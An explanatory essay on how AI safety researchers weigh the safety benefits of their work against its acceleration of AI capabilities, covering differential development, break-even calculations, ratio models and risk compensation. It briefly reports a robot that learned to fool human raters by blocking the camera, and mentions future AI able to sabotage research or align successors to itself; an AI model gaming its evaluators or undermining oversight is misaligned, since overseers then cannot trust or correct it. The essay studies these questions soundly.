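# How AI safety researchers judge whether their own technical work is net positive

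## What it means for safety research to be net positive

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and much of it also makes them more useful. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use RLHF to teach chatbots to decline dangerous requests, but it also makes them more helpful, so more people pay for them and developers can spend the money on more powerful models.

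A piece of safety research is net positive if, counting all its effects, it makes the expected outcome better than it would have been otherwise. "Expected" means averaged over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, so a project can be net positive and still turn out badly. The outcome that most AI safety researchers care about is a catastrophe in which people lose control of advanced AI or use it to do enormous damage.

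Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whether or not it does what people want. A model that can find security flaws in software has that capability whether its user is patching the software or breaking into it. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that safety work produces as a side effect. Truthfulness is one of their examples. Researchers can make a model state fewer falsehoods by making it more accurate, but this also makes it better at many other tasks.

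Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level of capability, such as doing the work of a human AI researcher. A safety method shortens timelines by a week if it raises a developer's revenue enough that AI reaches that level a week sooner. The counterfactual is what would have happened had the researcher not done the work, including who else would have done it and when. If a graduate student builds a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons, and a company would have built the same filter four months later, the student's contribution is having the filter four months earlier, plus whatever the company's engineers did with the time they saved. The sign of a contribution is whether its total expected effect is positive or negative. A monitoring tool can work as designed and still have a negative sign if it leads a company to release a model that does more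 harm than the tool prevents.

### Differential progress

To judge whether their work is net positive, safety researchers most often apply the principle of "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom reasoned that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He counted a development that helped attack and defence equally as neutral for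 security, unless a responsible country made it.

Bostrom also applied the principle of differential development to AI, and listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. He argued that people will have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other dangers, including those from nanotechnology. Two people can accept the principle and still disagree about whether to hurry AI, because the principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, and people still have to judge which ones are dangerous.

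Bostrom set the idea out again in his book *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) restated it for policymakers in *Differential technology development* because, according to their summary of the paper, only a limited community had discussed it until then. They compared it to promoting low-emission technologies to limit climate change. They wrote that using it requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to speed up or delay its arrival, and they found that both are sometimes possible.

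Governments and large funders can perhaps follow Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A single researcher cannot slow down anyone else's technology, so she can only speed up protective technologies, and she should avoid speeding up dangerous ones by accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika turned this into a rule for individual projects. They compared two improved versions of a baseline model, one that scores higher only on some measure of safety and one that scores higher on both safety and general capabilities. Only the first clearly helps, since the second may be no safer than ordinary progress would have made it, and its extra capability could do good or harm. They wrote that safety research should "improve safety more than it would have been improved by default", and that more cautious researchers should aim for almost no capabilities externalities. The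 advice has since reached teaching material such as *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page of an online AI safety textbook, which tells researchers to "differentially accelerate safety".

A project that improves the balance between safety and capabilities isn't necessarily net positive, though. It could still do harm, for instance by making AI systems more dependable tools for a dictator. And a project that slightly worsens the balance could still help if the extra capability was about to arrive anyway.

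### How safety work could do harm

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the main ways alignment work (making AI systems act as their developers intend) might increase risk.

The first risk that Guest and colleagues list is that safety research could speed up capabilities. An insight from safety work may help somebody design a stronger model, although they suspected that this effect is small, because so many people are already trying to build stronger models. Researchers who mainly want to advance capabilities may also describe their projects as safety work to get funding. Warnings about AI can speed up capabilities too, since an argument that AI could be very dangerous usually includes the claim that it could be very powerful. Concern about large-scale AI risk played some part in the founding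 of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which all went on to lead the advance of capabilities. One harm of faster development is that it leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), people have half as long to use the AI systems at each level of capability for safety research before stronger systems replace them.

Safety work can also speed up AI development by making models more commercially valuable, even if it produces no new technical insight. Customers pay more for a model that does what they ask, and developers deploy a model more widely when they consider it safer. Safety work may also remove legal obstacles, for example by making automated decisions explainable where the law requires it. The revenue pays for the next training run, and engineers use the improved models to help build the next ones.

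Safety research can also give false reassurance. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from human ratings. Instead, it learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked to the raters like a grasp. A company that relies on such ratings may release a system it would otherwise have held back. (It may also see the remaining danger clearly and release the system anyway, because other people bear most of the danger.) Even reassurance that is accurate about current models can mislead people about future ones. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved erratically in public in early 2023, it did little damage and made many people aware of alignment problems. Guest and colleagues thought that Microsoft could have used RLHF to make the chatbot less blatantly misaligned, and that the world may be better off because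 it didn't. Some safety researchers now acknowledge this kind of risk in their own publications. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which presents a safety training method for reasoning models, lists a false sense of security among the possible harms in its ethics checklist.

The last way safety research can do harm is by helping people with bad aims. An aligned system does what somebody wants, and that person may want something terrible. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) documents a mild version that already exists. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that their chatbots must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The companies can train these refusals with the same techniques that Western developers use to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb. *Misalignment or misuse?*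 (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers future AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. It argues that catastrophic misuse of such a system would be very hard without alignment techniques, because nobody could get it to carry out a plan reliably.

None of these writers concluded that the research should stop. Ball and Hackemann considered alignment necessary to prevent serious harm, and noted the objection that a government intent on censorship can simply ban the models it dislikes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung thought that some influential techniques probably raise misuse risk, but that the size of the effect depends on who has access to a model. They saw no equally direct path to misuse from work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to subvert it. Guest and colleagues expected that funders could reduce all four problems enough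 to make alignment work highly beneficial overall, but they gave no estimate to support this.

### How it helps

The intended, direct benefit of safety research is a system that causes fewer accidents or refuses to help a user commit a crime. But most safety research today is done on systems far less dangerous than the ones researchers worry about, so its value depends mainly on how much of it applies to later systems.

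*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models safety research as building a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability. If real safety knowledge behaves this way, a finding from this year will keep reducing danger for as long as AI development continues. Some findings won't, because a technique that works on present models may fail on stronger ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argued for starting early, citing a US Department of Defense report which estimated that engineers make about 75% of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development. Early research can also make a safety feature cheap enough for a hurried company to include, or produce a method before a crisis makes politicians willing to require one.

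Safety projects also train people who go on to other work. Someone who spends two years on a project learns how to run experiments on large models, and can later join a company's safety team or advise a regulator. She can also take the same skills to a capabilities team, so the value of training her depends on where she goes next.

A project may also help by demonstrating a problem without solving it. Guest and colleagues singled out "model organisms of misalignment", in which researchers deliberately produce a dangerous tendency in a model in the lab so that others can study it. They thought this work might reduce risk a good deal without making AI much more useful. A convincing demonstration can show other researchers what to work on and give decision-makers stronger evidence than an argument alone.

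### Why a contribution has no fixed sign

Almost any piece of safety work can have effects through both sets of routes, and which ones dominate depends on circumstances outside the work. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on the people who receive it. It even claims that safety advances "almost always shorten AI timelines". It doesn't conclude from this that they are harmful overall, since if advanced AI arrived later, there might be a large overhang (a surplus of computing power that a new AI system could suddenly exploit).

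The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives tools that find flaws in software as an example of defensive work that can also strengthen attackers. The same tool can have different effects depending on who gets it and when. If the people who maintain the software get it several months before anyone else, they can repair the flaws it finds. If everyone gets it on the same day, the result depends on whether attackers can exploit flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

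Timing matters for safety methods in the same way. Some researchers believe that most useful alignment work will happen later, when they can study more dangerous systems directly and get help from advanced AI. As Guest and colleagues pointed out, anyone who believes this should place less value on improving the balance between safety and capabilities now, though the balance will still matter later.

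A project can have almost no counterfactual effect, good or bad, if someone else would have done the same work. Companies have strong reasons to make their models more useful, so a publicly funded project that does this may only replace work a company would have done. In that case, the project has sped up AI very little, and it also deserves little credit for safety. A researcher who dismisses the acceleration because "someone would have done it anyway", yet claims the whole safety benefit, is using two different counterfactuals for the same work.

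### Three separate decisions

People who argue about whether some research is net positive often have different decisions in mind: whether to do the work at all, whether to publish it, or where to do it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

Suppose a researcher thinks she can find a training method that makes models more honest and, as a side effect, noticeably better at reasoning. She might judge the work worth doing because she will learn something about honesty that nobody knows. But publishing the method would make it available to every developer, including those who care only about the reasoning. Guest and colleagues suggested that researchers could share some findings of this sort only with people building safeguards for powerful systems. They also admitted that secrecy goes against scientific norms and makes results harder to check and build on, and concluded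 that it will often be the wrong choice.

The effects also depend on where she works. Inside a leading AI company, her method may reach a widely used model within months, and her employer gains a better product to sell. At a university, she has less influence on what companies deploy and probably less computing power, but she doesn't strengthen one company against its competitors. She could consistently think that the project is excellent and the company is a bad place to do it, or join the company for the sake of a different project.

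### Why the estimate is hard

The benefit a safety researcher is trying to estimate is a small change in the probability of an event that has not happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and that one unusually good research programme lowers it to 9.99%. If no catastrophe follows, nobody will be able to tell whether the programme contributed, and a catastrophe would not prove that the programme failed.

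Hendrycks and Mazeika described reliability in "nines": a system that works 99.9% of the time has three, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. The fourth nine cuts failures to a tenth but raises the success rate by only 0.09 of a percentage point, so an engineer needs thousands of trials to detect it. Engineers can't run trials for a failure that can happen only once. Safety researchers also need evidence that dangerous behavior is absent, even under conditions that nobody tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts this with mainstream AI research, where demonstrating what a system can do is enough. The 0.1% of cases that went wrong are more informative to an alignment researcher than a score of 99.9%.

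Gains in capability are much easier to see than gains in safety. Developers learn within weeks whether users like a model and how it scores on standard tests, while progress against large-scale risk depends on circumstances that seldom arise during development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that this will make safety research harder to speed up with AI than capabilities research. It also makes a single project harder to judge. A researcher who counts only what she can measure will find the capabilities externality and miss most of the safety benefit, but if she guesses at the benefit, she can make it as large as she likes. The externality is also measured in weeks or months of acceleration and the benefit as a change in probability, so to compare them she has to estimate how much danger a month of faster progress adds.

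## Weighing safety gains against faster AI progress

The simplest way to make this comparison is to turn the lost time into a probability too. A safety project is net positive if:

fall in the probability of catastrophe > days of acceleration × risk added per day lost

The research programme imagined above lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9.99%, a gain of 0.01 percentage points. Suppose that its methods also make models more useful, so that dangerous AI arrives two days sooner, and that having one year less to prepare would raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each lost day then adds about 0.0027 points of risk and two days add about 0.0055, so the programme is net positive by about 0.0045 points. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which changes one input at a time.

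| Case | Fall in risk (points) | Days of acceleration | Risk added per year lost (points) | Cost (points) | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.0100 | 2 | 1 | 0.0055 | +0.0045 |
| Methods work less well on later models | 0.0020 | 2 | 1 | 0.0055 | −0.0035 |
| Methods sell better than expected | 0.0100 | 5 | 1 | 0.0137 | −0.0037 |
| An extra year would halve the risk | 0.0100 | 2 | 5 | 0.0274 | −0.0174 |
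| An extra year would hardly help | 0.0100 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | +0.0095 |

In the starting case, the sign of the result flips if any one of the three inputs is wrong by a factor of about 1.8. Researchers disagree by far more than that about how much an extra year would help. The inputs also tend to be correlated. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard will probably expect her own method to achieve little and want as much time as possible. Both beliefs make the result worse, while an optimist's beliefs make it better. So a disagreement about a project may come from a disagreement about AI risk in general.

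The risk added per lost day may be zero or negative. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats investment, hardware and software as separate sources of overhang. If people stop improving software while the other two keep growing, more computing power will be available when AI starts to speed up AI research, so developers can run more automated researchers from the first day. In the model, if timelines are short, a pause in software progress can make the later acceleration much faster. A safety project that speeds up software a little might then add no risk, or even reduce it. The calculation also leaves out any benefits of having advanced AI sooner, such as new medicines.

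### The argument from small shares

Many safety researchers think they can skip most of this calculation. In *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, Paul Christiano explained why he was comfortable with the side effects of his work, which included helping make RLHF practical at OpenAI. He reasoned that even if he tried full time to speed up AI, he would be a small part of that effort, and he wasn't trying. But he was a much larger part of the alignment work that people would miss if AI arrived before it was finished. He concluded that his benefit to safety should outweigh his contribution to capabilities, unless alignment work hardly helps at all, which would be a better reason to stop. He later applied similar reasoning to RLHF itself.

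In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, the alignment researcher Charlie Steiner (2023) roughly estimated that 300,000 people work on AI and 300 work on alignment. If all 300,000 contribute equally to AI progress, each brings advanced AI closer by less than two minutes per year of work. An average alignment researcher achieves in a year what all 300 achieve in about 1.2 days. If extra time is valuable only because the 300 use it for alignment research, that researcher could bring advanced AI forward by up to 1.2 days a year and still break even, whatever a day is worth.

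That leaves a wide margin, but its size depends on who else uses the time well. If alignment researchers do only a tenth of the useful preparation, and governments and companies do the rest, the allowance falls to about three hours a year. It also shrinks as the safety field grows, because each lost day then wastes more people's work. The calculation also assumes that everyone in a group is equally productive, although one unusually good idea may speed up AI more than thousands of ordinary careers.

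Most of the disagreement is about how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities compared with a capabilities researcher. Defenders of the argument have guessed about a tenth as much, because safety researchers aren't trying to advance capabilities. Some critics think the two speed up capabilities about equally, and that the best alignment work may do so ten times as much. If safety researchers are better than others at seeing what advanced AI will need, the capabilities advances they make as a side effect may matter more than most researchers' main results.

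Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, made a version of this objection in Christiano's session. If safety researchers are broadly right about AI, they are probably right about some important things that the rest of the field has got wrong, so they could contribute as much to capabilities as a much larger group. She thought Christiano's overall point probably still stood, but that he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everyone else.

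Concern about AI risk played a part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which have produced much of the last decade's AI progress. This supports her objection, because if founding them counts as the safety community's work, the community was never a small part of the capabilities effort.

Defenders of the small-share argument reply that founding a company to build advanced AI is a deliberate decision to work on capabilities, so it is poor evidence about the side effects of, say, a paper on detecting deception. They also argue that the safety community had unusual influence in the 2010s because few other researchers took human-level AI seriously. Many now do, so one more safety researcher probably adds less to AI progress. Finally, they say that anyone who blames the community for the harm done by these companies should also credit it with making AI risk a mainstream concern.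 Critics answer that people still differ in how carefully they think about future AI, and that those who think hardest about it keep working out what everyone else should build next. The reply about deliberate decisions seems strong for someone deciding whether to publish a particular paper, but much weaker for someone deciding whether to recruit people into AI safety, since some recruits may go on to found companies.

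Christiano also thought that people pay too much attention to the chance that safety work is harmful, compared with the chance that it makes no difference. When someone asked how his research might turn out to be bad for the world, he listed five ways, roughly from most to least plausible, and put speeding up AI last. The first four were crowding out people who would have done better work, persuading others of mistaken conclusions, giving irresponsible projects social cover, and making people less worried about alignment. The break-even calculation leaves out these four harms, so a researcher who uses it has to subtract them from the fall in risk herself.

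### Steiner's technology tree

Steiner wrote his essay partly to answer the idea that safety research makes little difference among so much other research. He began with a game in which players unlock technologies along a branching tree. A technology unlocks faster the stronger the players' links to its prerequisites. Some technologies far along the tree are superintelligent AI, with safe ones colored yellow and unsafe ones red. As soon as anyone unlocks either kind, the hastiest researchers start to build it. The aim is for humanity to unlock a yellow technology before a red one.

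The difficulty comes from the other players. Some do pure research and want to unlock as much as possible. Others want a profitable technology, which is green on Steiner's tree. Some head for the nearest form of superintelligence, whether it is red or yellow. Others do want a yellow technology, but coordinating with them is hard. A strong player can take the shortest route to a yellow technology that doesn't pass too close to a red one. A weak player can't choose where the field goes, so she should guess which approach will dominate and do research that favours the yellow technologies within it.

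In this game, whether a piece of research is net positive depends on which later technologies it makes possible and what the other players do next. Steiner called research dual-use if it is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. In nuclear policy, the term usually means a technology that can itself produce either electricity or bombs. Steiner's definition also differs from asking whether a method improves both safety and capability scores today, since neither score has a fixed connection to whether people eventually align superintelligent AI.

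Steiner thought different kinds of alignment work have side effects for different reasons. RLHF has commercial uses because it does what its inventors intended, which is to get complicated human preferences into a model. He found this somewhat reassuring, since a method good enough to make dangerous AI practical should also be good enough to help make safe AI. But he worried that such methods would raise the value of building larger models before anyone knew how to build them safely. Robustness research, by contrast, is only one part of an alignment researcher's plan, and others can use the results to make models work in new settings without following the rest of it. Steiner worried less about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that makes entirely new capabilities possible.

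Steiner then argued that the relevant crowd may be much smaller than the 1000:1 ratio suggests, so an alignment researcher's effect on capabilities may not be negligible. He used robustness as an example. The 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper is about a fiftieth of that work. Most of those papers were about present-day applications, such as simple tricks to protect language models from attack. Someone who does robustness research because she expects superintelligent AI will choose problems that matter more for building it. Steiner guessed that this reduces the effective crowd to about 10.

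The same researcher makes up 1/300,000, 1/50 or 1/10 of the effort, depending on the comparison. The last figure is her share of the robustness research relevant to superintelligence, so to work out how much she speeds up AI, she also needs to know how much of AI progress depends on that kind of robustness. If it accounts for 1% of progress, her tenth brings AI closer by about nine hours for each year of work, which is within the allowance of 1.2 days worked out above. If it accounts for 10%, she brings AI closer by more than three and a half days, and the work fails the test.

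Steiner's numbers are also rough. ICML is one of several large conferences in the field, so a fiftieth of its robustness papers is a smaller share of the year's robustness research. Companies also keep some of their work private, which makes the share smaller still. His figure of 10 is a guess about relevance, which nobody has measured. His argument still shows that the headcount of the whole AI industry is the wrong comparison for specialised work, because most of those 300,000 people would never have worked on the same problem.

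He concluded that refusing all research with side effects would mean giving up on a good outcome, unless the situation was already hopeless and doing nothing might gain a few more months, but that researchers should sometimes drop a project that looks safe and worthwhile because of what it would make possible a few steps later. He suggested asking whether other people would want to use the result, and how they could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. He saw little value in doing the research and then keeping it secret, because secrets lose their value quickly. He thought researchers should mostly not look for results that would be bad for others to know.

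### Dual use as a ratio

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short online post, argues that most alignment techniques for current models both raise the chance of success and shorten timelines. It therefore favors comparing the sizes of the two effects over the common debate about whether a technique is "really" safety or "really" capabilities. On this view, RLHF's ratio of safety benefit to acceleration is too low, since it helps a great deal with the kind of alignment that companies need to sell a product and much less with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

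The post also applies the idea to jobs. It predicts that someone who joins an AI company to work on alignment will, by default, look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one that is just good enough to describe favourably to friends. People who have many ideas and drop them easily should do better than people attached to one big idea, because they can choose the project with the best ratio.

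A ratio is more informative than a label, but a researcher still needs a threshold to compare it with. Gooen and Shovelain proposed one in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015). They assumed that building general AI requires a fixed amount of further research, and that making it friendly (giving it values that people would favour) requires another fixed amount. In their model, the AI will be unfriendly if the general research is finished first. The threshold is the remaining friendliness research divided by the remaining general research, and the world as a whole has to achieve this ratio.

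In one of their examples, 2,000 units of friendliness research and 20 units of general research remain to be done, so the required ratio is 100:1. A project then produces 20 units of friendliness research and one unit of general research, a ratio of 20:1. That leaves 1,980 and 19 units, so everyone else now has to achieve about 104:1. By their test, the project has made things worse, even though it produced far more friendliness research than general research.

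A project can also exceed the required ratio and still be part of an effort that finishes too late. Gooen and Shovelain's second model includes the speed of research. Suppose, to use round numbers, that 2,000 units of friendliness research and 200 of general research remain, so the required ratio is 10:1. The rest of the world produces 20 units of general research a year and no friendliness research, so general AI is ten years away. A safety organisation that produces 210 units of friendliness research a year will finish in about nine and a half years, just in time. But if its work also adds five units a year to general research, general AI arrives after eight years, when the organisation has finished only 1,680 of its 2,000 units. Its ratio is 42:1, about four times the required ratio. To finish in time while still adding those five units, it would have to produce 250 units of friendliness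 research a year.

The result depends on the assumption that incomplete safety research is worth nothing. If 1,680 units would make AI much safer than none, the organisation was right to do the work despite the leak. One commenter on the essay also doubted that friendliness takes more research than general AI. Researchers might find a way to turn alignment into an ordinary engineering problem, which advances in general AI would then help to solve. Gooen and Shovelain did not define either kind of unit precisely, and they left others to estimate how much of each kind of research remains.

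The break-even calculation divides a project's reduction in risk by the days of acceleration it causes. The project is net positive if this ratio is larger than the risk added per day, but the ratio doesn't measure how much good the project does. A project with a tiny benefit and no acceleration has an infinite ratio, but one with a hundred times the benefit and slight acceleration may do far more good. A researcher who always chooses the best ratio may end up with harmless projects that achieve very little.

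### Turning an action into days

All of these methods need an estimate of how far an action moves the arrival of dangerous AI. Forecasters have recently made such estimates for decisions by whole companies. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses a great deal of computing power.) In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with a model built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated this.

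That is about one day gained for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic postponed a training run but didn't stop research, so its staff could keep improving their methods. Lifland expected more from a rule that makes a company wait before it uses each new model to help with AI research. He estimated that a 14-day wait for every model would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

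*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much superintelligence would be delayed if researchers had to wait before using new AI models. It estimates a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. The delays aren't longer because researchers would keep working with the best AI model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

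To get such numbers, forecasters first choose a milestone and estimate how much "effective compute" a company needs to reach it. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software, so a company can increase it by buying chips or by finding better methods. The forecasters then simulate how fast effective compute grows, including AI's contribution to AI research. They run the simulation with and without the action, and the difference between the two arrival dates is the delay. They are unsure about most of the inputs, so they repeat this with many different values and report the median delay.

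It is hard to estimate how much effective compute a milestone needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their group originally relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. But nobody knows what task length, if any, would show that AI can replace a company's software engineers. The group now prefers to measure how much AI speeds up those engineers and extrapolate the trend.

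A safety researcher can use the same approach for her own work. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year and her method makes all training 1% more efficient. Her method then advances AI progress by about a day and a half, slightly more than the 1.2 days allowed above. If someone else would have found it three months later, most of that acceleration disappears at that point. The hardest part of the estimate is judging whether the method will improve training by 1%, by 0.01% or not at all, which she can't learn from the simulation. If her work speeds up AI mainly by attracting customers or investors, she also has to guess how much of the extra money will go into new models.

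An estimate in days also leaves out how people use the time and what other benefits a wait might have. Two days are worth more if a company spends them testing its next model than if nobody does anything differently. Lifland thought that Anthropic's 14-day wait would be useful as practice for longer ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a wait of perhaps nine months, which would, among other benefits, postpone the point at which AI systems become able to sabotage AI research or align the next model to themselves.

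The forecasts behind these estimates also change quickly. In August 2026, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November all its authors expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It also warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions. An estimated delay of two or three days can still be useful when the forecasts shift by far more than that, because the forecasters compare two simulations that share the same assumptions, and a mistake that moves both arrival dates equally doesn't change the difference between them. The estimate is more sensitive to mistakes about how much AI research depends on having the newest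 model, which largely determines how much progress a company loses while it waits.

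## Models of how developers respond to safety research

The break-even calculation takes the fall in risk from a safety project as given. But a developer that learns its systems have become safer may build a more capable one, or release it more widely, than it otherwise would. Economists call it risk compensation when people behave more dangerously because a system has become safer. The economist Philip Trammell set out a simple model of it in *Notes on risk compensation*, with an AI company as his running example. He took no view on how large the effect is for AI, but suggested that RLHF might be a case of it, since companies may feel comfortable releasing stronger models once RLHF has made them more reliable. Guest and colleagues had discussed the same idea as "the dangerous valley problem".

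### Trammell's model

The model has three quantities. Capabilities (C) combines how capable the AI is with how widely the developer deploys it, and C = 0 is the highest level that carries no risk of catastrophe. S is the amount of safety work, which outsiders finish before the developer chooses C. The last, k, is how much worse the developer considers a catastrophe than life at C = 0.

The probability of survival is

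P = exp(−C/S)

More capabilities lower it and more safety work raises it. If C and S both double, it stays the same. The developer scores a catastrophe as 0 and survival as C + k, so its expected payoff is

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

When the developer raises C slightly, the payoff from surviving grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and the chance of surviving shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps going until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. It therefore chooses

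C = S − k

If S is smaller than k, even the first bit of risky capability costs more than it brings, and the developer stays at C = 0. Otherwise, putting S − k into the survival formula gives

P = exp(k/S − 1)

The table shows what happens as outsiders do more safety work. In the last column, the developer cannot raise C above 3.

| Safety work (S) | C chosen, k = 1 | Survival, k = 1 | Survival, k = 0 | Survival, k = −1 | Survival, k = 1, C at most 3 |
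|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

The parameter k measures how much better the developer considers life without risky AI than a catastrophe. When k = 1, safety work lowers the chance of survival. If safety (S) rises from 2 to 4, the developer raises capabilities (C) from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61% to 47%. A researcher who overlooked the developer's response would expect C to stay at 1 and survival to rise to 78%. When k = 0, the developer raises C in proportion to S, so safety work doesn't affect survival. Safety work raises survival only when k is negative, which means the developer would rather risk everything than go without risky AI. Trammell thought k was usually positive.

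He compared safety work to a better way of growing carrots. When carrots become cheaper, a shopper buys more of them, and she may buy fewer potatoes if she sees the two as substitutes. Similarly, safety work makes each gain in capabilities less risky, so developers may pursue more capabilities and accept a lower chance of survival. In aviation, for example, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

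Later safety work made each flight much safer, and the last column of the table shows why. Passengers gain little from reckless flying, so airlines have little reason to trade further safety improvements for more risk. An AI developer also faces a limit, because at some point more capability costs more than it earns, even if it carries no danger. If that limit is 3, the developer reaches it at S = 4, and from then on survival is exp(−3/S), which rises to 69% at S = 8. But survival doesn't return to the 61% it had at S = 2 until S = 6, so a researcher may do harm by contributing early, even with the same kind of work that does good later.

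Even if safety work lowers the chance of survival, whether it is net positive depends on how one values the outcomes. With k = 1, as S rises from 1 to 2 to 4, the expected payoff by the developer's own values rises from 1 to 1.21 to 1.89, because the developer considers the extra capabilities worth the risk. For someone who values life at C = 0 at 10 on the same scale, the expected value falls from 10 to 6.7 to 6.1. A commenter on the essay doubted that safety researchers and AI companies differ much in their values, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the risk is. Trammell replied that he would expect values to differ between people who mainly want amazing results within a few decades and people who care about the very long future.

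### Which assumptions matter

The result depends on who moves first. If the developer settles on C before outsiders do their safety work, the work can only help. Real developers respond after a delay, during which the danger is lower. The delay also makes the response hard to notice, since a researcher who sees no change in deployment a month after her paper may be looking too early. The model leaves out the possibility that the developer cuts its own safety work because outsiders have done some of it.

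The choice of survival formula changes the size of the effect more than its direction. In the comments, Trammell tried P = 1 − C²/S instead and found that survival is again constant when k = 0, but at two-thirds. With k = 1, survival still falls as S rises, but only from 89% at S = 1 to 78% at S = 8. Both formulas assume that safety work makes large amounts of capability less risky. A researcher can avoid some of the problem by working on the system a company was going to deploy anyway, if that work doesn't make it much safer to deploy the stronger system the company was holding back.

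Extra safety work can lower survival even when the developer knows the risk exactly, as it does in the basic model. If the developer instead believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S − k. Every outcome is then worse, and extra safety work still lowers survival, from 22% at S = 2 to 17% at S = 4 when k = 1. The developer compensates more if it overrates each further improvement, so Trammell preferred work that lowers risk by more than people think it does.

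### The evidence from driving

Risk compensation is also called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. According to Trammell, the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR racing, which Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) studied. But many studies in other areas, including some follow-ups to Peltzman, found little or no compensation.

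Trammell gave two reasons not to dismiss the idea that people compensate for safety measures by taking more risks. First, drivers would obviously take more care if their cars had no seat belts and a metal spike on the steering wheel. Second, studies may miss the effect because drivers need years to learn that their cars are safer and change their habits. The spike example shows that some compensation exists, but not that ordinary safety improvements cause much of it. The point about delay is reasonable, but it could be used to explain away almost any study that found no compensation. Trammell concluded that compensation is probably only partial in most cases, since safety measures usually seem to help when people measure their effects.

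He thought the limit on C explains much of the difference between ordinary roads and racetracks. A commuter gains little by driving as fast as the car allows, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. AI companies that compete for customers and investors look more like the racing drivers, although a model with one developer leaves out how rivals respond to each other.

### Whether developers are holding back

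A commenter raised the strongest doubt about applying the model to AI, pointing out that it depends on "meaningful restraint". A developer can respond to safety work by speeding up only if worry about safety was slowing it down. The commenter saw no such restraint at the time and thought there might never be any, in which case "safety work is purely good". Trammell agreed that safety concerns were not holding companies back much, but thought there was a good chance that this would change once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks. Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model may be an early sign of this change.

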